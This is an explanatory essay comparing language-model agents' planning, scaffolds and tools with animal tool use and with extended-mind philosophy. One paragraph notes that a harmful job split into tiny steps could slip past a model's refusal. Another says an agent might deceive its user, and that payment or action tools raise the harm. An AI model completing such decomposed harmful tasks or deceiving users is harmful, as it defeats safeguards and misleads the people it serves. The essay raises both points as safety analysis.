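A simpler scaffold was also easier to learn. It deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake, and the model wrote them again. One student that learned to request these deletions itself got 97% of the familiar bracket problems right, compared with 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect checker. On unfamiliar problems, the student got 68% right and the teacher 87%.

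In another task, arithmetic problems with 20 operations, longer reasoning fully made up for the lack of a scaffold. A model trained on only the first few steps of the working did far worse without its scaffold than with it. When the training included 19 of the 20 steps, its accuracy without the scaffold jumped to match that of the model with the scaffold.

Some of the checkers in these experiments also supplied answers, so the experiments do not purely test whether a model can learn to search. In the arithmetic task, the checker compared each step with the correct solution. The perfect version of the Sokoban checker ran its own search to see whether the puzzle was still solvable. A student that lost such a scaffold also lost a source of correct information. The theorem covers only short reasoning, but the students wrote out whole records of a search, so it does not directly explain their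 failures.

The mathematics experiment avoids the first problem because its scaffold has no checker. It tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose language model, on problems from mathematics competitions. In the largest version, the model wrote 64 separate solutions. Further calls combined them in groups of four, leaving 16 solutions, then four, then one, for a total of 85 calls.

On 500 test problems, a single attempt was right about 31% of the time and the 85-call version 43.6% of the time. The best same-size students levelled off at about 36%. They recovered most of the benefit of small trees but little of the benefit of large ones, and their accuracy collapsed when the trees had three levels of combining. Training more of the student's weights added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion scored higher than the teacher.

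With 500 problems, each of these percentages could be off by about four points, but the gap between 43.6% and 36% is probably real. The larger student may have beaten the teacher without learning to do what the scaffold did, because larger models are usually better at mathematics to begin with.

Gai and colleagues also tried this scaffold on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights trained specifically to write proofs for olympiad problems. Trees of five to seven calls gave no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did, but its record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what fits in the model's context window. A scaffold large enough to help a strong model may therefore be too large to train into that model by this method.

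### Whose foresight is it?

Foresight requires a representation of the future, which in these systems may be in the designer's head, in a search program's data, or in text the model produces. One way to find it is to change the goal and see what else has to change before the system plans correctly again.

In MAKER, a person has to change the procedure when the goal changes. The prompt gives the third peg as the goal, but the procedure depends only on the previous move and the current position. If somebody changed the goal to the second peg but not the procedure, a model following the procedure would still build the tower on the third. The procedure also works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, more than two million correctly executed moves would build the tower on the second peg.

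A call to the model could in principle produce a different move because the procedure no longer suited the goal. Voting would discard that move unless most of the other calls agreed with it. Voting would therefore remove good ideas that the model rarely has, along with careless mistakes.

MAKER resembles a young squirrel that stores food before its first winter. Each step serves a later result that the squirrel or language model taking the step doesn't need to represent. But the squirrel's routine evolved without anyone planning for winter, while MAKER's moves depend on the foresight of its designers, who knew exactly what the finished tower should look like.

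The A* search used in Sokoban comes much closer to foresight. If the target moves, the same procedure can find a new route. Before the player makes a move, the search queue contains positions the player could reach several moves later. Little of this depends on the model, because ordinary A* search can solve these puzzles alone. The model's suggestions mainly shortened the record of the search, by about 36%.

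One could compare the queue to the place-cell sequences that traced a path to the chocolate before the rat set off. But the rats had learned the arena's layout and where the chocolate was themselves, whereas programmers gave Gai and colleagues' search the rules of Sokoban, the target and a way of estimating the distance to it.

The model contributes more when nobody can write down the legal moves in advance. In the mathematics experiment, the scaffold determined only how many solutions the model wrote and which ones went into each later prompt, and it would stay the same for a different problem. All the mathematical content, including any plan for solving the problem, came from the model. Tree of Thoughts is in between, because the model proposes the steps and may rate them, while a program decides which ones to pursue.

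In some systems, neither the model nor the program around it does all the planning. When the scaffold in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* rejects the model's plan, it substitutes one from its own search, so the agent may follow the model's plan for part of a job and the program's for the rest. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) suggests a way to measure such divisions. It splits a planning scaffold into four layers, which track the agent's beliefs, make plans, reflect on results and revise the plan. Experimenters can then examine each layer separately and see how much work is left for the model.

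None of these arrangements meets the criteria for integration drawn from the animal evidence. The goal comes from outside, and the search usually doesn't change the model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes the reward that guides such a search as an external signal, which the system discards after the task without changing the weights. When a rat practises a maze, by contrast, deliberation at the fork gradually gives way to habit within the same brain. Gai and colleagues attempted something similar by training student models on the records of a search, but this required a separate round of training, and in most cases the student had to be larger than the model that had done the search.

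The location of the plan also matters for safety. Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting a task into tiny steps makes a system safer, because each call sees only a small part of the task, people can audit it more easily, and the model has less opportunity to coordinate something harmful across calls. This is a good argument if the danger is that the model will form a harmful plan of its own, but small steps don't help if a person or a search program supplies the plan. A model that would refuse to help with the whole job might then complete every step, because no single call would contain enough of the plan to reveal its purpose.

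## Tools in language-model agents and in animals

A language-model agent can carry out a plan only through tools, whether the plan comes from a person, a search program or the model. These tools are programs that the scaffold runs when the model outputs a call to them. In research on animals, a tool is an object that an animal uses to get at something else, such as a stick for reaching meat in a tube. The agent or animal may have chosen the tool for a later use, or may be repeating something that worked before.

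### From request to result

Suppose somebody asks an agent to add up a company's travel costs for the spring and email the total to a colleague. In this invented example, the work could go as follows:

1. The scaffold puts a description of each tool into the prompt, with its name, what it does and what details it needs. This agent has tools for reading a file, running a Python program and sending an email.
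2. The model produces a request in the prescribed format. It contains the name of the file-reading tool and the name of the expenses file.
3. The scaffold checks that the tool exists, that the details are complete and that the agent has permission. If a check fails, the scaffold returns an error message, and the model can produce a corrected request.
4. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the contents of the file to the prompt, marked as the result of that request.
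5. On the next call, the model produces a short program that adds up the 412 amounts in the file. The scaffold runs it and returns the total.
6. The model produces a request to send an email, including the address and the text. Many scaffolds would ask the user to approve this step. The scaffold sends the email and returns a confirmation.

The file reader gives the model the company's accounts, which were not in its training data. The Python program adds the amounts exactly if it is written correctly, whereas a model that produces a long sum token by token can get a digit wrong. The email tool affects the outside world. The model writes the same kind of text for all three requests, which differ only in how the scaffold responds. A request for the wrong file wastes a few seconds, but nobody can take back an email once the colleague has read it.

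Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, similarly divides tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something. He collected 177,436 public tools that were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, so these figures don't measure how often agents called the tools. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carried out financial transactions.

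Stein argues that the model determines whether an agent tends to misbehave, and the tools determine whether this tendency leads to harmful actions. An agent that can only analyse data might deceive its user, but it can't delete a database. Giving it a payment tool could therefore make it much more dangerous without making it better at planning.

### Programs that the model writes for itself

A tool that runs code is unusual because the model can use it to make other tools. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, was an early example. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new skill, such as making a particular object. The scaffold ran the program in the game and returned any errors, and GPT-4 revised it until a separate call judged the task complete. The scaffold then saved the program in a "skill library" so that it could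 be reused for similar tasks or as part of a more complicated skill. The library still helped when Wang and colleagues started the agent in a new Minecraft world.

Voyager wrote programs that carried out actions, and some later agents also write programs that predict what an action will do. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games that writes a simulation of each game in Python. The agent checks the simulation against what it has seen so far, simplifies it, and tries out plans in it before making a move. Fox and colleagues observed something similar when Claude Fable 5 played with their complete log. The model wrote a script that replayed the logged actions through its own simulation and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The model then revised one of the rules it had inferred.

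ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the same scaffold, which gave it a sandbox, an isolated place to run code. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board and search for solutions. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find its way, then added combat_solver.py, which contained rules for fighting, and patrol_solver.py, which modeled the patrols' movements. A fourth program, sync_state.py, checked predictions against what happened on the board. Astra also kept notes, and for longer games it produced small libraries of code.

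In the Sokoban experiments, programmers supplied the rules and the search, whereas Astra had to discover the rules of tu93 by playing and also wrote the solvers. ARC Prize cautions that the people who tried these games could not run code and had no scratchpad, so the results with this scaffold reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools.

It is less clear how much of the toolmaking came from the model rather than its prompt. Fox and colleagues report that Rodionov's scaffold has a prompt of about 600 lines, which tells the agent to write a simulator and keep it up to date. With their own prompt of about 30 lines, GPT-5.5 scored within four percentage points of its result with Rodionov's scaffold. Detailed instructions to build a simulator therefore seem to add little to the score, but this doesn't show that a model would build one if its prompt didn't encourage it to.

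These tools are also short-lived. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a 2026 paper on four versions of such an agent, describes a workspace that lasts for one game, with nothing carried over to the next. This keeps the test fair, but the agent has to write another maze solver for each new game that has a maze. Outside the benchmark, people publish and reuse tools that AI helped to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers (small programs that provide tools to agents) in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. He treats tools that AI systems both conceive and build as a future possibility.

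### Using one tool to get another

An agent that writes a solver must still move the player, just as a crow that gets a longer stick must still reach the food. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven crows problems that required up to three tools. In the hardest version, the meat was deep inside a clear tube. A crow had to use a short stick to pull out a medium one, use the medium one to pull out a long one, and then use the long one to reach the meat.

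A crow called Betty did this on all three of her attempts. Two others, Pierre and Uék, managed only the versions that needed two tools, although Pierre twice got the meat in the hardest version by fetching a twig from outside the test room. All three had practised pulling sticks out of tubes with their beaks. Three crows without this practice failed at first to get any food when they needed a second tool, and only one later learned how.

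Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a picture of a banana. When the banana was out of reach, the pigeons pushed the box under it and climbed up. Pigeons that had learned only one part never solved the problem. Psychologists call combining learned behaviours in this way chaining. The crows' practice matters because they had learned to pull out sticks and to reach for food with sticks, and might have combined the two habits in the same way.

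Wimpenny and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a new apparatus and gave the crows no practice at pulling tools out of it. Corbeau, a crow that had not taken part before, used one tool to get another on his first trial. Between the first and second sets of trials, Corbeau's success rate on the three-tool problem rose from 30% to 69%, Pierre's from 70% to 100% and Uék's from 40% to 62%.

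Chaining does not explain Corbeau's first trial well, but the crows' mistakes are evidence against detailed planning. They often tried to reach the food with a stick that was too short. In the first experiment, Uék also kept pulling out tools when there was no food to reach. Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of planning but did not rule it out.

A crow that can see every part of a problem might solve it step by step, without thinking ahead. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used a wooden screen so that crows could see only one stage at a time. In one task, a crow picked up a short stick and could take it to either of two tubes, one containing a stone and the other a longer stick. The meat was in a box that opened only when the crow dropped a stone into it, so the crow had to fetch the stone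 and ignore the longer stick.

Eleven crows started with this task. Four reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 with few errors, and four more did so within 43 trials. In the reverse task, which started with a stone, only four of 14 crows reached the standard. Another experiment included trials in which the crow already had the stone it needed, so the correct choice was to go straight to the meat. Four of eight crows passed, so these four weren't just following a routine of fetching a second tool.

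Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead, which seems too strong. The crows had a lot of training, making an average of about 31 errors in one stage, and most also needed many trials of the test. As in the planning test by Boeckle and colleagues, the memory of the box might also have been enough to make the stone attractive. Saturn's 20 correct trials out of 20 are hard to explain by learning during the test, but he then failed the experiment with the shortcut. A crow named Saturn was also the only one to fail Boeckle's test, and the three that passed it share names with crows in this study. The research teams overlap, so the studies probably used some of the same birds and should not count as fully independent evidence.

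Goffin's cockatoos, Indonesian parrots, can also learn to use two tools in sequence. In *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin's cockatoos*, Osuna-Mascaró, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) put a cashew behind a membrane. A bird needed a short, stiff tool to tear the membrane and a long, flexible one to get the nut out. Seven of ten cockatoos solved the task, two of them on their first trial in about half a minute.

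A cockatoo could use both tools by treating the membrane and the nut as separate problems. Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues therefore made five birds climb or fly to the box, which sometimes had no membrane and needed only the long tool. Four of the birds carried both tools together at least once. In the last phase, Pipin took both on all 22 trips to the box with the membrane and on 11 of 22 trips to the box without it. Once Kiwi had begun carrying both regularly, he took both on all 17 trips to the box with the membrane and on 5 of 16 to the other. Figaro began carrying both only late in the last phase. From session 10 onwards, he took both on all nine trips to the box with the membrane and on seven of nine to the other, which looks more like a habit of bringing both. Only Kiwi took the single tool more often than chance when it was enough, so the evidence that cockatoos choose tools to suit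 the box comes mostly from one bird.

### Keeping a tool and bringing one along

A crow with a stick in its beak has to put the stick down to eat. In *Context-dependent ‘safekeeping’ of foraging tools in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, van der Wal and colleagues (2015) recorded what nine crows did with their tools after getting food out of a log. The crows kept the tool safe in 84% of 176 cases, usually under a foot and otherwise in a hole. They put it in a hole 26% of the time when the log was 1.3 metres above the ground, compared with 11% when the log was on the ground. Holes were safer, since only one of the 39 tools that crows first put in a hole fell, while a quarter of those held underfoot fell when the food was awkward to handle.

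The crows may have taken more care up high because a fallen tool is harder to recover. They may also have been nervous on the ground and paid less attention to the tool.

Crows also take slightly more care of better tools. Klump, St Clair and colleagues (2021), in *New Caledonian crows keep ‘valuable’ hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools*, found that crows kept their self-made hooked tools safe 95% of the time, compared with 87% for plain sticks from the forest floor. Hooked tools get food out faster and take more work to make. However, the crows may have been less familiar with plain sticks, or may have followed a rule of thumb based on the plant that hooked tools come from. When researchers supplied hooked and plain tools made from the same plant, the crows showed no clear difference in how often they kept each type safe, although they put more of the hooked ones in holes.

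Goffin's cockatoos also learn to keep their tools. idw's *Cockatoos keep their tools safe*, a university press release, reports that the birds kept them more often on a high platform than on a low one, where they began doing so after losing a few. Learning from losses could produce this behaviour even if the birds don't anticipate their next meal.

Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo, provides a clearer case of keeping a tool only when it will be useful again. He made a 1.4-metre rake from a branch, used it to pull in food, and started wedging it into the fence during pauses. In *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, Mulcahy (2018) tested whether this depended on there being more food to come. Riau saw a container of fruit, raked in two pieces, then waited a minute while an experimenter hid the container. He hung up the rake 59 out of 60 times when fruit was left, but only once out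 of 12 times when he had seen that the container was empty.

The rake had just brought Riau food in both situations, so a fixed liking for it can't explain the difference. Nor did he hang up a lighter tool, which he could easily hold while he waited. However, the evidence comes from one animal and a one-minute delay. Riau might also have learned to drop the rake and leave when the container was empty, without thinking about the next piece of fruit.

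The wild chimpanzees brought some tools to termite nests and got others there. Of the 337 tools whose source Musgrave and colleagues could determine, the chimpanzees had brought 60.5% to the place where they used them. They brought probes, which they make from particular plants and which wear out quickly. They mostly picked up stout digging sticks at the nest, where sticks from earlier visits last for weeks. They never brought the twigs they use to clear holes in mounds, because twigs are easy to find there. Seven times, a chimpanzee arrived at an underground nest with both a probe and a digging stick.

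This pattern makes sense if chimpanzees know what they will find at the nest, or if they have learned a separate routine for each tool over many years. Infants never arrived with a tool, while juveniles brought 61% of their fishing probes with them and older chimpanzees brought 85%. Musgrave and colleagues mention an experiment in which captive apes needed at least eight tools for a later task but made fewer than two on average.

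### How far the contrast holds

For an agent with ready-made tools, the comparison with these animals looks like this:

| | Language-model agent | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user or developer | The animal, which wants the food |
| Who chooses the tool | The model, from a list in the prompt | The animal, from what is around |
| Who makes the tool | Programmers | The animal in the wild, often the researcher in experiments |
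| What feedback returns | Text, after the tool has run | Sight and touch during use, then food |
| What the user keeps | Whatever the scaffold saves | What it has learned, and sometimes the tool |

The contrast between agents and animals holds up best for goals. ARC-AGI-3 weakens it a little because nobody tells the agent how to win a game, but somebody still set the agent to play. Animals use tools for their own purposes. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of how animals come to use tools, mentions a captive kea, a New Zealand parrot, that had lost the upper part of its beak and started using a pebble to preen itself.

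The choice of tools depends more on the situation. Pierre could fetch a twig that the researchers had not provided. An agent limited to reading files and sending email can't add a calculator to its tools, but an agent that can run code can write one.

Language-model agents and animals differ least in who makes the tool. Astra's patrol_solver.py modelled moving patrols so that the agent could plan around them, which represents the future at least as explicitly as anything researchers have inferred from a chimpanzee's probe. Programmers have published many maze solvers, so a model trained on their code may have written maze_solver.py out of something like habit. That explanation is less plausible for programs that had to include the rules of an unfamiliar game.

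Programs can also improve the feedback a model gets. A crow feels its stick touch the meat and can correct the movement immediately, while the model receives nothing until the scaffold returns a result. But with sync_state.py, Astra could discover errors in its picture of the game before basing another plan on it. The crows in Wimpenny's second experiment did something a little like this when they swapped a short stick for a longer one before trying either on the food. They made such swaps more often than the reverse.

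If the scaffold deleted patrol_solver.py, Astra could write a similar program from its weights alone, much as a crow that drops its stick can make a new one. But what Astra had learned about the patrols would survive only in its notes or the log, whereas practice at the three-tool problem changed Corbeau himself.

Errors in saved programs can also be harder to notice than problems with a stick. A crow finds out that a stick is too short as soon as it fails to reach the meat, but a program with an outdated rule, like the ones Claude Opus 5 wrote for m0r0, can still run normally and return a plan.

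## When something outside the brain counts as part of the thinker

Whether experience changes an agent's planner depends on whether the agent's files are part of the planner or only something it consults. Philosophers have argued about where to draw this line since the 1990s, mostly with people in mind.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known philosophical argument for extended cognition. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. The player can imagine a shape turning or press a button to turn it on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio had calculated that imagining a quarter turn takes about a second, while choosing the button and turning the shape takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits, which they would otherwise do by imagining the turn.

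Now suppose that a future player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. They see no good reason to exclude the button, which does the same job, just because it is outside the skull. The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head.

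Their other example is about belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does in the same way Inga's memory guides her.

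One could object that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook, and learned the address by looking. Clark and Chalmers reply that one could equally say Inga only believed the address was in her memory. Nobody explains Inga's walk that way, and Clark and Chalmers think the extra step is just as pointless in explaining Otto's.

They don't treat everything that a person consults as part of the person's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

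- Otto always has it, and rarely acts without checking it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information out without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, lists only the first three. A book in his home library would not be part of his mind by those standards, and neither would Google on his phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find there. But without the last condition, a forged entry in Otto's notebook would become his belief as soon as somebody wrote it.

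Clark and Chalmers also conclude that Otto himself, not just his memory, is partly outside his body. Damaging his notebook could then be morally similar to injuring him.

### Part of the thinker, or only connected to it

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks two plus two is four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with one. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely connected to the muscle but aren't part of it.

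Clark replies that he never thought a pencil or a notebook could think by itself, any more than a single neuron can. His claim is about the notebook's role in the whole system. A blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), quotes him as finding it "almost unintelligible" to call a single part of a thinker cognitive or noncognitive.

This answers the joke but doesn't explain which connections are close enough to make something part of the thinker. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think the accusation raises a good question. They require the system as a whole to take responsibility for the meaningful activity within it.

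Adams and Aizawa decide what counts as part of the thinker by looking at the parts themselves. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived content", which is meaning that does not come from a social convention. The words "53rd Street" written in a notebook refer to a street only because people have agreed on how to use those marks. People can't agree in the same way on what a group of neurons will mean, because nobody knows which neurons to pick out. Human memory also shows regular patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list, which Adams and Aizawa don't expect to find across notebooks, photo albums and electronic organisers.

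Clark asks us to imagine Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and look at them later. We would surely call this memory, although the words get their meaning from convention. The example counts against the view that every part of a thought must have non-derived content, but Adams and Aizawa say they never held that view and exclude only a process that has no such content at all. The notebook on its own has none, while Otto reading his notebook has plenty, so the result depends on the original question of whether the reading and the notebook are one process.

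Clark's better reply to the point about patterns is that many animals might not qualify as thinkers if thinking had to follow the detailed patterns of human memory. He prefers a looser test, which requires that the person trusts the information and that it guides their choices, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways.

The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a different objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He compares extended cognition with embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but happens inside the organism. Suppose you are alone in a room with your best friend and want to speak to her. You can turn towards the only thing that moves, without needing a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the brain's job easier, but we don't need to call it part of your mind. Embedded cognition can likewise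 describe Otto as a man whose brain makes good use of a notebook. Rupert argues that if both views explain the facts equally well, we should keep the one that requires less change to our existing theories.

Some supporters of extended cognition argue that we can't understand thinking without including its surroundings. Rupert answers that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion.

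Clark and Chalmers would say that their explanation of Otto is simpler, but Rupert only has to add that Otto reads the address before he walks. For people, embedded cognition seems to explain about as much as extended cognition and to assume less. Rupert accepts that extended cognition is possible but doubts that it is a good theory of how people actually think.

Kim Sterelny, also a philosopher, objects that notebooks are in public space. As Clark reports the argument, signals inside the body pass between parts that evolved to cooperate, while perception has to deal with predators, rivals and liars. A person therefore has much more reason to check a notebook than a memory. Clark replies that people often don't check what they see. Film viewers can miss a large change in a scene because they rely on the scene staying the same, and Otto relies on his notebook in the same way. Clark thinks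 the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if he began to suspect forgeries and double-check the entries.

Sterelny set out his own view, the scaffolded mind, in 2010. Outside resources support thinking to different degrees, depending on how much people trust them, how closely a person and a resource have become fitted to each other, and whether one person or a whole group uses them. On this view, Otto's notebook is an extreme case of a very common kind of support. Sterelny compares this support with cooking, which does some of the work of digestion even though a saucepan is not part of the digestive system.

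Clark moved some way in this direction in his 2008 book *Supersizing the Mind*. He still held that thinking can extend beyond the body, but he described it as centred on the organism. The brain and body remain the most active part of the system, and they bring in the other parts.

### Trails and webs

These positions are easier to test on organisms simpler than Otto. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons. It leaves slime behind as it crawls and avoids places that already have slime. In 2012, Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and some sugar. On clean jelly, 96% of the slime moulds got around the barrier. Only 33% did on jelly already covered with slime, because the trail no longer distinguished explored ground from new ground.

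The trail does a job that a rat does with its brain, so the parity principle counts it as memory. The trail is always available and the slime mould always responds to it, but the slime mould can't have consciously accepted anything. If conscious acceptance were necessary, no slime mould could have an external memory. The trail keeps the slime mould from searching the same place twice, but this isn't foresight, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the slime mould represents the sugar it will reach later.

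Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, tried to measure this kind of external memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another particular observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she next sees a folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded before.

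They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose one observation without losing any information about what comes next:

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

H is the full history, H′ is the history with one observation removed, and O_{t+1} is the next observation. The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reader can drop the unfolded page from her history because the folded page already implies it.

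This definition is so broad that it includes things most people would not call a memory. For example, if the only way into a kitchen is through the hall, seeing the kitchen guarantees that you have seen the hall, so the kitchen is an artifact of the hall.

Martin and colleagues then trained small programs, much simpler than language models, to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The programs learned only from a reward at the goal. In one version, the shortest path was visible on the ground, and in another the ground was blank. They also varied the programs' size. If a small program with a path did at least as well as a larger one without one, they counted the difference in size as memory that the environment had supplied.

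A program with 16 weights for each possible move did better with the path than a program with 64 weights did on blank ground. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programs of this type with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal without a path. Programs with fewer weights also received a smaller picture of their surroundings, so size was not the only difference. Martin and colleagues avoided the second problem by using another type of program, a neural network that always received the whole picture. A visible path also let some of these networks match larger ones.

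The researchers drew most of these paths themselves, so a program could navigate by a path it had never taken. In the version closest to the slime mould, the program left a fading trail wherever it went. With this trail, a program with 256 weights performed as well as a larger one without a trail, but the result for 400 weights was too weak to rule out chance. No program received a reward for leaving or following a trail.

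In slides for a talk about the work, Martin (2026) gives the argument behind the measurements. Reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If a smaller agent reaches the goal, the environment must have supplied the rest. Rupert could deny that the amount is fixed, since a visible path may make the task easier, so that it takes less capacity in total. Martin and colleagues note that a program can follow the shortest path by responding to a few horizontal and vertical pixels. Geometric landmarks also helped some programs, although a landmark is not a record of anything the program did. Clark and Rupert would both expect the surroundings to help. The experiments measure how much they help, but don't determine whether the surroundings are part of the agent.

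Japyassú and Laland argued in 2017 that a spider's web, which the spider builds itself, can be part of its cognition. A spider detects prey through vibrations in the threads, and it can change what it notices by adjusting their tension. In an experiment that Watanabe published in 2000, hungry spiders built tighter webs than well-fed spiders and ran to small flies more quickly. Well-fed spiders also responded quickly to small flies when Watanabe put them on the tighter webs. The tighter web is therefore part of the reason a hungry spider responds quickly to small prey.

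This resembles a fixed-model comparison, because Watanabe changed the web while the spider's state stayed the same. An embedded explanation is still possible, since a tighter web may carry stronger vibrations to the same brain. But the web is more than a convenient part of the surroundings, because the spider made it and its own hunger determined how. A language-model agent, by contrast, normally gets its goal from a user.

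### Numbers and tokens for chimpanzees

Captive chimpanzees can learn to use symbols that people give them. *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (Clark, 2006) describes a task in which a chimpanzee called Sheba saw two plates of treats. Whichever plate she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, so she would get more by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one. When the treats came in containers with numerals on the lids, she pointed to the smaller number.

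*Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) reports the same result with several chimpanzees. None could reliably choose the smaller amount of candy, but all of them immediately made the better choice when numerals replaced the candy. Boysen and colleagues think the sight of the candy interfered with the choice, and the numerals removed the interference.

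The chimpanzees who improved had already learned number symbols, as Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson specify in a later paper. To a chimpanzee without this training, a numeral would be a meaningless mark. *Primate Numerical Competence*, a review of number skills in primates, attributes such abilities to human teaching in captivity. The teaching had to change the chimpanzees' brains, or they could not have understood the numerals on the day of the test, so the comparison depends on a change in the brain as well as in the outside support.

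A language model that has trained with a particular scaffold poses the same problem in a fixed-model comparison.

With numerals in place of candy, the chimpanzees may have done better because they could reason about quantities in symbols, or because they no longer saw something tempting. Boysen and colleagues' explanation includes both, and the experiment can't separate them.

Another experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen shows even more clearly that training with symbols changes the animal. According to Clark's article, they taught chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs of different objects, such as a shoe and a cup. After they took the tokens away, the trained chimpanzees could recognise that a pair of cups is like a pair of shoes because the objects in each pair are the same. Chimpanzees without the training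 seemed unable to do this.

The researchers suggested that each pair reminds the chimpanzee of the matching token, so it only has to notice that it is picturing the same token twice. If so, the tokens had become part of its thinking through ordinary learning. No token was present during the test, so whatever produced the improvement must have been in the chimpanzee.

Not every animal needs tokens. In 2015, Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, after long training in matching single items, matched pairs in this way without tokens for "same" and "different". Some baboons have also learned the task without tokens, after thousands of trials. These results weaken the idea that only an outside symbol can make this kind of thought possible. They don't show how the tokens helped the chimpanzees, because the crows and baboons are different species and were trained differently.

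A cleaner experiment would give every animal the same symbol training and vary only whether the symbols are present during the test. If the animals did equally well without the symbols, the benefit would come from what their brains had learned. An agent with fixed weights can't learn from its notes in this way between calls.

### Digital Andy

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) applied the argument about Otto to a language model in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. Its memory store contains 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, divided into short passages. For each question, a program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, without changing the model's weights.

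Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions with and without the store. One was "Who is Otto?" Without the store, the model wrote about the German origins of the name, while with it, the model correctly described the man with the notebook. But it also identified Otto without the store when they told it to impersonate Clark. The information must already have been in the weights, and the model needed only a hint to use it.

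The store did add something, since only the version that searched by paragraph could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. The version that searched by longer sections failed because it did not find the passage that mentioned her. Smart and colleagues themselves judged the answers, informally and from one attempt per question, so the examples are more useful than the overall comparison.

They think a store can count as memory even if the model already has the same information, as long as the answer depends on the store. If Inga chose to look up an address in a notebook, the notebook would play the same role for her as for Otto, even if she could have remembered the address. This seems right, and researchers could test whether an answer depends on the store by putting a false passage into it and seeing whether the answer changes.

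A harder problem is that Otto decides to open his notebook, while in Digital Andy's case the program around the model does the searching and the model only receives the results. The program also takes in the user's question and passes on the answer, so one could just as well call the model part of the program's extended mind. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy probably doesn't qualify as an extended system, although they disagree about how much this problem matters.

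They expect systems that let the model start a search to avoid the problem. In one type, the token probabilities in a first answer determine whether to search. Ordinary code can compare those probabilities with a fixed limit, so the model may have little control. A tool call is a clearer case because the model's own output requests the search. Even then, the scaffold calls the model, runs the search and determines when the job is over. Tool calls therefore make the model more like Otto, but they leave open whether the scaffold is part of the model or the model is part of the scaffold.

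### Testing an agent's notes

A programming agent with a notes file can meet several of the conditions better than Digital Andy does. If the scaffold puts the file into every prompt, the notes are more constantly available than Otto's notebook, which he can't read in the dark. If the agent has to search for them, they are available only when the model requests the right search. The parity principle also supports counting the notes as part of the thinker, because people would readily call the same facts the model's memory if they were in its weights.

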